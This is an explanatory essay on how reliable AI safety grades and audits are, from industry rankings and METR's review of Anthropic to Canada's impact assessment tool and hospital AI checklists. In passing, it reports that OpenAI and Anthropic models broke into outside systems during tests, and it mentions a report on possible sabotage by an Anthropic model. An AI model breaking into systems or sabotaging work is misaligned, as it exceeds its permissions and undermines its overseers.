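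But this can't explain most of Mistral's result. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek also release open-weight models, and all three scored higher. Mistral had promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework but, according to Stelling and colleagues, had not done so. It also did not answer the institute's survey. A company that releases open-weight models could do both. The indicator on further training is in the current harms domain. If Mistral's grade in that domain rose from an F to the B- that Anthropic received, its overall score would rise by at most 0.45, from 0.33 to 0.78, which is still below Alibaba Cloud's.

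Mistral's point about controls is more useful as advice for choosing a model than as a complaint about the ranking. A hospital that adds careful checks to a Mistral model could be safer than one that uses Anthropic's model carelessly. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) similarly says that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. However, the freedom to add safeguards to an open-weight model also allows criminals to remove them, so there is good reason to consider open weights in a ranking that covers risks to society.

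### One incident after a good grade

In July 2026, the month the Summer edition appeared, the two companies with the best overall grades, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. A good grade means at most that serious incidents are less likely, so these disclosures don't show that the grades were wrong.

Suppose a well-run company has a 10% chance of a serious incident in a year and a badly run one has a 30% chance. After seeing a good grade, we might be 80% confident that a company is well run. If it then has an incident, our confidence should fall to about 57%, so the grade is still more likely right than wrong. A year without an incident should raise our confidence only to about 84%, so a clean year is weak evidence that the grade was right.

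Comparing companies by their number of known incidents can also be unfair. A company that tests more models or has more users has more chances for something to go wrong. A company that searches its old records and publishes the incidents it finds will seem less safe than one that doesn't search.

### What a proper test would need

There are too few leading AI companies for a good statistical test. With the twelve that SaferAI scored, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant. If the scores were as unreliable as one psychiatrist's, we would expect their correlation with harm to be at most 0.52, so the study would miss even a perfect relationship between what they measure and harm more often than not.

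Deployments are more numerous, so a health ministry could test the hospital checklist by scoring every hospital that uses the assistant, including those reluctant to take part, and keeping the scores secret. Over the next six months, pharmacists who had not seen the scores could check a random sample of discharge summaries from each hospital for serious medication errors. Unlike deaths, these errors are common enough to count, and the pharmacists would not depend on staff to report them. The ministry would have to define a serious error in advance and account for some hospitals treating sicker patients who take more medicines.

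If the true correlation between safer practice and fewer errors is 0.5, and the reliability is 0.6 for the scores and 0.7 for the error rates, the researchers should expect to observe a correlation of about 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.7), or 0.32. They would need about 75 hospitals for an 80% chance of detecting it. They should also check whether the score predicts errors better than a measure that is easier to obtain, such as the hospital's error rate from the previous six months. If the vendor replaced the model halfway through, they would need to analyse the two periods separately.

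Even a strong correlation would not show that raising a hospital's score makes its patients safer, because well-funded hospitals might have both better scores and fewer errors. To find out, the ministry could randomly choose half of the hospitals to improve clinician review now and the rest to do so a year later. If the first group made fewer serious errors than the second during that year, the ministry would have good evidence that clinician review deserves its weight in the score.

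## Who the assessor is and who pays

The pharmacists in that test would not know the hospitals' scores, so they could not favour the hospitals that had done well. Most auditors lack this safeguard because they know which hospital or company they are scoring, and often it pays them.

### Three ways to be wrong

An assessor can give a wrong score because they are unskilled, inconsistent or biased. An assessor who can't read the AI assistant's logs lacks skill. One who would give the same evidence a 50 on Monday and a 75 on Thursday is inconsistent. A biased assessor regularly scores too high or too low, whichever suits one side.

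Averaging helps with inconsistency but not with a shared lean. Suppose each auditor's score is the true score, plus a lean b that all the auditors share, plus a random error with standard deviation s. The typical (root-mean-square) error of the average of k auditors is then:

typical error = √(b² + s²/k)

If auditors share a bias of 8 points and each has a random error of 10, one auditor's score is typically wrong by 12.8 points, the average of four by 9.4, and the average of a hundred by 8.1. Adding auditors reduces the random error towards zero but does not change the shared bias.

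Poorly trained auditors often make errors that look random, because they miss different things and their mistakes partly cancel. But if none of them can read the logs, they will all miss the doctors who never open the patient's record, and their average score will be too high, just as if they had all favoured the hospital.

Auditors' biases can also cancel out if half lean one way and half lean equally far the other way. Courts rely on something like this when each side brings its own expert, but in an AI audit usually only one side hires an expert.

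### Forensic experts and the side that hired them

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues tested whether experts favour whoever hires them. Some American states allow a court to keep sexual offenders confined after their prison sentences end, based partly on an expert's score of their risk of reoffending. The researchers trained experienced psychologists and psychiatrists for two days on two scoring tools, and 108 of them returned weeks later for what they thought was a paid consultation.

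Each expert first met a real lawyer for about 15 minutes. The lawyer claimed to work for either the prosecution or the defence, assigned at random, and hinted at more work to come. The experts then scored up to four files, which were the same for everyone. Only four experts saw through the deception.

The first tool, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, is scored out of 40 and requires judgements such as whether somebody is glib. For three of the four offenders, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest effect in the study was 0.85 standard deviations, which means that a random prosecution expert would give a higher score than a random defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side had no effect.

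Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that when researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher in 29% of the pairs. Ordinary error should produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. The second tool, the Static-99R, leaves less to judgement, and experts' scores on it favoured their own side less. The difference between the two sides was statistically significant for only one of the four offenders.

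Experts on the same side also disagreed a great deal. *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013), a psychologist's account of the study, reports that the prosecution's experts gave one offender from about 12 to 35 points, and the defence's experts gave from about 17 to 34. Inconsistency between experts therefore affected any single score more than bias toward their own side did. Averaging the scores of 25 experts on each side would cut the random spread to a fifth, but the two averages would still be about three points apart.

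The experiment had no group working for a neutral party, so it can't show whether experts on both sides were biased or only those on one. It also can't separate the effect of hoping for future work from that of feeling part of the lawyer's team. But it rules out the explanation that lawyers simply pick experts who already agree with them, and the pressure was mild compared with that of real cases, on which experts spend weeks or months. Palo Alto University reports that in an earlier study of actual trials, the ICC between opposing experts was only 0.39.

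The participants agreed that the problem existed, but mostly saw it in others. Those in public service blamed private practitioners, and older experts blamed younger ones. An auditor's sincere assurance of impartiality is therefore weak evidence.

Experts also choose whom to work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death penalty cases. Those who opposed the death penalty more strongly were more likely to refuse all such work, or to refuse it only from the prosecution. Something similar could happen in AI auditing. If the people most worried about AI companies refuse to work for them, the remaining auditors will have milder views, even if no client influences them.

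### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to reduce bias in assessors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Highly polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported it to the regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose certification.

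These rules did not work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, though a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed the system for a random half of 473 plants over two years:

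| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Independent rechecks | Almost none | A random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | A bonus in the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

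To measure false reporting, the researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat the auditors' readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. For airborne particles, ordinary auditors reported 73% of plants at 75% to 100% of the legal limit. The engineers found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit.

Random mistakes would not cluster just below a legal limit. Lack of skill can't explain the pattern either, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the reformed one, where their incentives were different. Some false reporting continued under the reformed system. Its auditors reported 39% of plants as just under the particle limit, while the engineers found 14% in that range.

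The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. The size of this effect depends on a few extreme readings. It drops to 0.11 if the researchers cap the top 1% of readings, although they give good reasons for thinking those readings were real.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. The researchers also argue that the reforms depend on each other. If rechecks were the only reform, for example, a reputation for leniency would still win an auditor business.

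A health regulator could copy most of this for hospitals that use AI. It could assign auditors at random, pay them from a levy on all the hospitals, and send a second auditor to one hospital in five. Unlike pollution readings, quality scores often have no right answer, so the second auditor should recheck facts, such as how often the signing doctor opened the patient's record. If auditors earned a bonus for matching another auditor's opinion, they would only learn to guess that opinion.

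### Two counts of the same 32 companies

An assessor whom the company doesn't pay can still do a poor job. New York City requires employers that use automated tools to help make hiring or promotion decisions to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year and to publish a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces this law, and in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of its enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

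Neither team worked for the companies. Some of the difference may come from the word "potential", since a possible violation is easier to find than a proven one. Each office may also have been slightly biased, because a department looks better if few companies are breaking its law, and auditors who check a department look better if it has missed something. But a gap this large suggests that one team looked much harder or knew better what to look for. Averaging the two counts would not help, so somebody would have to review the disputed cases one by one.

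### SaferAI, G42 and the AI Safety Index

The researchers scored a framework that their own organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42 write. This may have biased their scores, since people tend to find their own advice convincing. Stelling and colleagues disclose the connection in two footnotes, but readers can't judge from the disclosure how large any bias is.

A fairly small bias would be enough to erase G42's three-point lead over Meta. A one-step change of 25 points on each of about eight criteria of average weight would close the gap. The internal review might not catch such a bias, because the reviewers belonged to the same team and could share it.

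There is no sign that the researchers favoured G42, and its 24% score is low. They gave G42 only 25% for having an executive in charge of risk, for example. Its best result was 38% for governance, second only to Anthropic's 49%. The simplest check would be for outsiders to rescore the frameworks of G42, Meta and Google DeepMind with the company names removed. SaferAI has published its reasons for every score, so the outsiders could see exactly where they disagreed.

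Scoring in the AI Safety Index is further removed from the companies, though it still depends on what they disclose. The Future of Life Institute chose seven outside reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but convictions can bias an assessment as well as money can. The Index gives companies credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute itself, against developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Reviewers who accept the institute's invitation may be more worried about AI than most experts are, in which case Anthropic's C+ could reflect the panel's views as much as Anthropic's performance.

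In its latest survey, the institute asks companies whether their outside evaluators have financial or governance ties to them or depend on them commercially. The institute could publish its own reviewers' answers to the same questions.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR refuses payment for its evaluations, which avoids the most obvious problem in Gujarat, where firms paid their own auditors. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR relies on donations, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

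In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe that AI had doubled its speed. METR then spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewing its staff.

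In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In a separate review, it said Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration.

The two estimates aren't directly comparable, even if the difference looks like Anthropic leaning in its own favour. Anthropic compared its research speed with how fast it would go without AI, while METR compared the models' progress with their earlier progress and had two more months of data. METR could also be biased the other way, since an organisation that exists to study dangerous AI might be quick to find danger. However, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential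 RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If he is right, METR is less likely to have read the data wishfully.

METR still depends on the companies for access, and a company can decline to invite a critic back. METR's record with Anthropic is reassuring so far. In March, METR (2026) found the evidence in a report on possible sabotage by one of Anthropic's models generally clear. In May, METR (2026) was more critical of another report, which it thought did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from AI-automated research was very low. Anthropic gave METR access again three months later.

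Outsiders can't fully check METR's November findings, because Anthropic removed much of the evidence before publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admits this but argues that the details would have helped other developers go faster. One answer, equivalent to the rechecks in Gujarat, would be to show the full evidence to a second reviewer chosen by someone other than Anthropic or METR.

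### A board for audit standards

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, want a permanent independent body to decide how auditors should examine AI. They argue that internal audits easily turn into safety-washing, in which a company uses an audit to look safer than it is. They prefer outside audits, but only with credible standards, and they don't trust the industry to write those.

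Manheim and colleagues want a board, and not just a document, because AI changes too quickly for fixed rules. Early in 2023, for example, programs such as AutoGPT began linking copies of a language model to carry out plans with many steps. Auditors who had tested only the text the model wrote would have missed this ability. A board could keep revising what auditors must look for. It would also have them examine how a company builds its models and whether its staff take safety seriously, as regulators do in aviation and nuclear power. Manheim and colleagues point out that financial auditors already get wide access to a company's records while keeping its secrets.

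In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a body to oversee the financial auditors of public companies, but the companies still choose and pay those auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that a proposal to make companies change auditors regularly failed despite support from three former heads of the financial regulator. Gujarat had certified auditors and a standard report format, but 29% of readings were still falsely reported as within the limit. A board for AI would probably achieve much more if it also assigned the auditors, set their fees and rechecked their work.

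### Why an insider may still score better

The best argument for internal assessors is that they know more. At the largest factory in Kuusisto's study, the company's own evaluator knew that nobody investigated near-accidents, while Kuusisto gave the factory credit for its written instructions. An AI company's engineers likewise know which tests they rushed and which alarms everybody ignores.

This knowledge can be worth more than independence. Suppose insiders lean 5 points in their employer's favour but have a random error of only 4, while outsiders have no lean but a random error of 10:

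| Number of assessors | Typical error, insiders | Typical error, outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 3.2 |

With these figures, a hospital that can afford only one assessor would get a more accurate score from an insider. Outsiders become more accurate once there are four of them. But an insider's bias may grow when a contract or product launch depends on the score, and a reader can't easily tell whether it has.

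It also matters which insiders do the scoring. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of a credit rating agency whose internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. An AI company could likewise give the scoring to people who report to the board and have no part in launching products. Few companies promise this. SaferAI scored twelve frameworks and gave seven of them 0% for internal audit.

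The hospital could use both an insider and an outsider. A member of staff who knows the wards would first score the five factors in confidence, and then an auditor whom the hospital had not chosen would give the official scores. The auditor should look hardest at any factor that the staff member scored lower than the auditor did. Staff have little reason to invent faults in their own hospital, so a lower score from one of them probably means the auditor has missed something.

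## Where the scores deserve more and less trust in AI deployments

Even an honest auditor with nothing to gain will judge some factors better than others. An auditor who checks the hospital's access control may have examined hundreds of permission settings before and learned within minutes which ones were wrong. No auditor has had such practice predicting how a new AI model will handle a newly discovered disease.

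### When expert judgement is sound

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out two conditions for skilled judgement. The surroundings must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice and quick, clear feedback. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on these conditions even though they held opposite views of experts and had expected to disagree. Kahneman studied the mistakes people make when they trust their intuition, while Klein studied how firefighters and nurses make good decisions under pressure.

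Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Infections have early signs, and the nurses soon found out which babies were ill. Experts who made long-term political forecasts did no better than ordinary newspaper readers, because history is too irregular for such cues to exist.

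Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he was infecting them. Safety auditors get a milder kind of false confirmation when most of the sites they pass have no disaster the following year, because most of the sites they fail don't have one either.

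Many professionals are skilled at only part of their job. Kahneman and Klein report that financial auditors can be expert with "hard" data, such as the money customers owe, and much worse with "soft" data, such as signs of fraud. Their source is a personal communication from another psychologist, which is weak evidence alone. But it fits the industrial studies, in which assessors agreed more about ventilation than about communication. Auditors' confidence doesn't help much to show which of their judgements are skilled, because people can feel just as sure when they have no skill.

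### From firmer items to weaker ones

These two conditions suggest a rough order for the items in an AI audit, though nobody seems to have tested the whole order.

| Kind of item | Evidence an auditor can get | What could show the score wrong | When a model update makes it stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and access settings | Policies, permission lists, a test account | A second auditor repeating the check | Only if the update adds functions or permissions |
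| Operating controls in a narrow deployment with outcome records | Tests on past cases, planted errors, error counts | Error counts over the next few weeks | At once |
| Staff's actual use of safeguards | Logs, observation, confidential interviews | Later logs and more planted errors | Within weeks, as staff change their habits |
| Safety culture | Interviews, surveys, the handling of past reports | Staff turnover, whistleblowers or an accident, perhaps years later | Slowly, if at all |
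| A model's behaviour in conditions not yet met | Stress tests, simulations, incidents elsewhere | The first real case | At once |

Scores for documents and settings deserve the most trust because the auditor can check both directly. But confirming that a policy exists doesn't show that anyone follows it. A vendor's update can also make a correct score out of date, for example by letting the assistant read appointment letters that nobody meant it to see.

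The hospital's discharge summaries are a good example of a narrow deployment. Doctors and the assistant do the same task thousands of times, the patient's record usually contains the right answer, and many errors come to light within weeks. An auditor could become skilled at judging such a deployment, but only by learning later how the hospitals fared. Most auditors leave after the report, so a health regulator could send them each hospital's error counts six months later to improve their judgment. The vendor has changed the model since the hospital tested it on past cases, so the results are good evidence only about the earlier model.

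Staff's use of safeguards is harder to judge because people behave differently in front of an auditor. Their use of safeguards can also get worse even if the software doesn't change. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence of automation bias, the tendency to become more passive and less watchful when an algorithm is in charge. If the assistant makes four serious errors in every 1,000 drafts, a doctor who reviews 200 drafts has about a 45% chance of seeing none, and may by then have stopped reading carefully. A better model could therefore make clinician review worse, so an auditor should check the logs again a few months after any update that improves the drafts.

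Safety culture means the shared habits and attitudes that affect safety, such as whether a junior doctor would report a consultant's mistake. The cues are ambiguous, since a ward with few incident reports may make few errors or may punish people who report them. Feedback is also slow, so even an experienced auditor may never have learned which impressions were right. An auditor should still ask about culture, because the answers can show where to look next, but it seems unwise to let a high culture score turn a hospital's fail into a pass.

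Scores deserve the least trust when they concern a model's behaviour in new conditions. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters whose experience of ordinary fires doesn't cover a fire in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding. An AI auditor is in the same position when a hospital opens a children's ward or starts treating a new disease. The score should therefore record which conditions the hospital has tested, not how well the auditor expects the model to perform in the rest.

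For this last kind of item, Klein's "premortem" may help more than a score. Team members imagine that their plan has failed disastrously, and each spends two minutes writing down why. People can think of more criticisms when they treat failure as certain. The hospital's staff could imagine that the assistant had harmed a child, and the auditor could then test the causes they suggest.

### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

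Canada's federal departments must complete a scored checklist, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, for software that makes or helps make administrative decisions, such as who gets a visa. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the measures a department takes to reduce the risk:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
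|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Risk reduction and mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

A higher score means more danger. The percentage score puts the system in one of four levels: Level I (little to no impact) up to 25%, Level II (moderate) up to 50%, Level III (high) up to 75% and Level IV (very high) above that. The level determines what the department must do, including how much people must take part in decisions. From Level II upwards, the department must arrange a peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

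A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points can deduct 15% from its risk score, but one that earns less gets no deduction. Suppose a system has 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, which puts it in Level III. With 61 mitigation points, it stays there. A 62nd point takes it past the 80% mark and lowers its risk score to 76.5, or 45%, which puts it in Level II. Two officials who disagree about a single mitigation question could therefore put the same system under different rules.

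Adding up the points can also hide a grave risk among smaller ones. A system with the maximum points for impact and decision, and none for anything else, would score 60 out of 169, or 36%, which is Level II ("moderate"). A real system with such serious effects would almost certainly get points for its data too, but a minimum level would still be safer, such as a rule that any system with severe and irreversible effects on people's health starts at Level III.

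The rule for unknown answers also seems to be a mistake. Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring option. This is cautious on mitigation questions, where it denies them credit, but on risk questions it makes a system look safer the less its owners know about it. The Treasury Board could fix this by requiring departments to choose the highest-scoring option for risk questions they can't answer.

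Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, reports that Treasury Board staff set each question's points by judging how significant it is compared with the others. Departments then assess themselves. An official who oversees the tool told Kaye that the assessments had improved but varied in quality. IT departments had often done the early ones without anyone who knew much about law or human rights.

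The totals aren't comparable over time either. In an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's tool, the maximum risk score was 126 points. A system with 70 points would have scored 56% of the maximum then, but would score 41% now. Anyone comparing assessments from different years has to compare the answers instead of the totals.

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines a real assessment of a system that sorts applications for Canadian visitor visas. The system can approve an applicant's eligibility, but only an officer can refuse a visa. The immigration department's assessment came out at Level II and described the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Only nine of the 65 risk questions called for a long written answer, so the form holds little detail about how the system works in practice. A peer review by Canada's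 National Research Council concentrated on the firmer kinds of item, praising the documentation and the choice of an easily explained model, and mostly left aside how officers made decisions.

Das and colleagues then read applicants' posts on Reddit. One pregnant woman needed her parents with her for the birth, but their visas had been refused. Another applicant planned to apply for a second permit because of a time-sensitive job offer. Das and colleagues argue that waiting and uncertainty shape decisions about family and work, and that the form doesn't adequately capture this. The posts can't show that the software caused any refusal or delay, and people with bad experiences are probably more likely to post. But they suggest it would be worth adding a question about what happens to applicants while they wait.

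No published study seems to have tested whether two teams would assign the same Canadian system to the same level, or whether systems at higher levels do more harm.

### Two schemes for hospitals

The Coalition for Health AI, an American group that includes health systems, companies and patient advocates, does not use a total score in its *Responsible AI Checklist (RAIC) for Health AI* (2024). A "Reporter" gathers the evidence for each criterion, and a "Reviewer" then marks the criterion as met, partly met, not met or not applicable. The checklist is meant to give decision-makers enough evidence to judge the benefits and risks for themselves, not to serve as a pass-or-fail test.

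An invented example in the checklist shows how the score for a single criterion can reveal a problem that a good total could hide. A hospital uses AI to predict which children will have severe asthma attacks. The Reporter writes that emergency admissions have fallen overall, but that Black patients have more of them than other patients at the same risk threshold. The Reviewer marks the criterion "partial" and asks why the hospital chose that threshold.

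Some criteria are hard to answer consistently because they combine several questions. One covers whether the organisation has standard definitions of harmful events, whether staff record events according to them, and whether it detects and reports them promptly. Two Reviewers could both answer "partial" for different reasons. The Reviewer also reads the Reporter's explanation before answering, so agreement between the Reviewer and the Reporter would be weak evidence that the score is right.

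The Coalition chose most of the criteria by survey, generally including those that at least half of the respondents rated "extremely important" or that people judged so after further discussion. This gives the list some claim to content validity, but a hazard that few respondents had encountered could easily be left out. The checklist's introduction describes plans to test it in real organisations but gives no results on reliability or patient harm. In May 2026 the Coalition for Health AI (2026) published newer guidance, a set of "playbooks" with basic controls in eight areas, and said hospitals could use them to prepare for a certification that was about to open.

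The Joint Commission (2026), an independent body that accredits American hospitals, has offered that voluntary certification for responsible use of AI since June 2026. Its standards cover governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training. The certificate applies to the organisation and not to any AI product, so a patient can't use it to judge whether one hospital's summaries are accurate. The launch announcement includes no reliability or validity results.

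Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey was the first health system to earn the certificate, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Hackensack Meridian 1st system to earn Joint Commission AI certification* reported in July. Biz New Orleans' *BENZAIT Powers Nation's 1st Healthcare AI Certification* describes how a consulting firm prepared its client for the review by assembling evidence for each standard and bringing the client's procedures into line with the standards. The certification took three weeks, but the client had been using its framework for four years. Some of the preparation was probably useful in itself, since it included new rules for monitoring AI tools and reporting safety problems. But a hospital that can't afford such help might do worse in the review without being any more dangerous.

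### Finding weaknesses, ranking, and pass or fail

How reliable a score must be depends on how people use it. A score used to find weaknesses needs the least reliability, since a false alarm wastes only some of the hospital's time.

Modest evidence suggests that checklists help people notice problems. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, had 38 students fill in one of three forms, including Canada's, for an imaginary video chatbot. Afterwards, half of the students changed their minds about which value, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent. Five students added stereotyping to their main concerns, and all five had used Microsoft's form. The forms directed the students' attention, which helps only with the harms they list. The study used students, imaginary products and a single 80-minute class, so it doesn't show that the forms make real systems safer. One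 student also noticed that many of the Canadian form's mitigation questions were about whether a procedure existed, with no requirements for its content.

Ranking hospitals requires more reliable scores, especially when the scores are close. Suppose one hospital deserves five more points than another, and assessors' totals for the same hospital have a standard deviation of 8. If a different assessor scores each hospital, the worse one will score higher about a third of the time. Averaging the scores of four assessors for each hospital reduces this to 19%. Sending the same assessor to both hospitals also helps, because a strict assessor will be strict with both. A ranking should therefore put hospitals into a few broad groups unless the gaps between them are large.

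A pass or fail decision can need the most, because a single point can close a deployment or let a dangerous one continue.

### The hospital at the pass mark

The hospital's weighted total was 66.75, and its pass mark is 60. Suppose 66.75 is the average that a very large group of assessors would give, and that individual totals vary around it in a bell curve with the same assumed standard deviation of 8. The chance that the average of k assessors falls below the pass mark is then:

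chance of failing = Φ((60 − 66.75) / (8/√k))

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For one assessor, the value is −0.84 and the chance is about 20%. The table also shows the opposite mistake, for a worse hospital that truly deserves 55:

| Assessors | Standard deviation of the average | Chance of wrongly failing the hospital at 66.75 | Chance of wrongly passing the hospital at 55 |
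|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 20% | 27% |
| 2 | 5.7 | 12% | 19% |
| 4 | 4.0 | 5% | 11% |
| 9 | 2.7 | 0.6% | 3% |

With a standard deviation of 5, one assessor would wrongly fail the first hospital only 9% of the time, so a regulator should measure the actual standard deviation before deciding how many assessors to pay for. The assessors' errors must also be independent. If half of the variance came from something they all shared, such as a training course, four assessors would still wrongly fail the hospital 14% of the time. A regulator could reasonably start with one assessor and add three more only if the first total was within 10 points of the pass mark.

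More assessors can settle the hospital's total score, but not whether weak clinician review should be enough to fail it, because that is a choice between rules rather than a measurement. Even if a thousand assessors agreed on exactly 66.75 for the total and 25 for review, the hospital would pass under the weighted sum and fail under a rule that requires at least 50 for review.

Whether to keep using the assistant depends partly on how many serious errors it makes, how many doctors catch, and how many doctors made without it. Suppose the hospital releases 2,000 summaries a month, the assistant makes four serious errors per 1,000 drafts, and hurried doctors catch three errors in ten. Of the eight serious errors a month, about six would reach family doctors. If doctors caught nine in ten, about one would. But if doctors had sent out ten serious errors a month when they wrote the summaries themselves,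 the assistant would be an improvement even with hurried review, and closing it down could harm patients. If it made 40 errors per 1,000 drafts, 56 a month would get past hurried doctors, and few people would defend letting it continue.

Somebody still has to decide how many of those errors are acceptable in return for the doctors' time. That should be the board or the regulator, and it should decide before it sees the scores, so that nobody can fit the rule to the result. In this case, the hospital has not tested the vendor's latest version, so it doesn't know whether it is nearer to six errors a month or 56. **The board should treat the 25 for clinician review as a bar, whatever the total, until new tests show that few serious errors get through or doctors start checking the drafts properly.**

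### Which practice addresses which fault

Each of the usual remedies addresses a particular fault and does little about the others:

| Fault | Practice that addresses it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A confident assessor sways the rest | Independent scoring before discussion | Mistakes that all the assessors share |
| An average hides disagreement | Published individual scores | Disagreement about what counts as safe |
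| Strong factors hide a dangerous weakness | Floors for critical items | The choice of which items are critical |
| The result depends on debatable weights | Recalculation under other weights | Errors in the scores themselves |
| The score doesn't track harm | Tests and incident data beside the score | Rare harms and unreported ones |
| The deployment has changed | Re-audit after changes | Changes that nobody noticed |

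Independent scoring adds little work, since the assessors only have to write down their scores before they talk. They can still discuss the evidence afterwards and correct plain mistakes, as long as the report keeps both the original and revised scores. Publishing the individual scores without names should make assessors less likely to soften them to please a client. It would also show the hospital's board any disagreement behind an average.

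An auditor can recalculate the total under different weights in a few minutes with a spreadsheet. If clinician review had 20% of the weight and the other factors kept their proportions, the hospital's total would be 73. With 50%, it would be 55. An auditor who reported "66.75, or between 55 and 73 under other reasonable weights" would warn the board that the pass depends on a debatable choice. There would be no reason to argue about the weights if every reasonable set gave a pass.

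Incident data can reveal harms the assessors never thought of, but the number of reports is a poor measure of safety because it also depends on how much a hospital encourages reporting. The content of the reports is more useful, especially when hospitals share them. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). The Joint Commission requires hospitals with its AI certification to monitor quality and to have voluntary reporting of AI safety events (TechTarget, *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification*). Shared reports could also give auditors some of the feedback they need to become skilled. An auditor who had read reports of 50 faulty discharge summaries from other hospitals would have a much better idea of what to look for in the next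 one.

A re-audit can repeat only part of the original audit. After a model update, the hospital could rerun its past cases and plant new errors within days, check that the permissions haven't changed, and leave the policies until the next full audit. Canada requires departments to update their assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change. The hospital can respond to a change only if it knows about it, so its contract should require the vendor to announce every new version before it goes live.

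### Replacing judgement with measurement

Some critics want to get rid of subjective scores. In *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, Murphy and Matthews (2026) point out that teams under pressure to launch a product have an incentive to understate its risks, and that optimism makes this easier. They propose 64 observable factors in place of general ratings of how likely and how serious a harm is. To assess the risk that a system will treat people unfairly, for example, an assessor would check whether anyone had tested it for bias, how diverse the affected population was and how often such incidents had happened before.

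Breaking a vague question into narrower ones is a good idea and gives a critic something to check, but it still requires judgement. Assessors could easily disagree about factors such as the "maturity" of a compliance programme or the "stability" of a vendor, and choosing the 64 factors also took judgement. Murphy and Matthews add the factor scores together, so the total could still hide a grave weakness. They partly justify the approach by citing American policies that require AI to be objective, but the passages they quote are about ideological bias in what models produce, not how assessors score risk.

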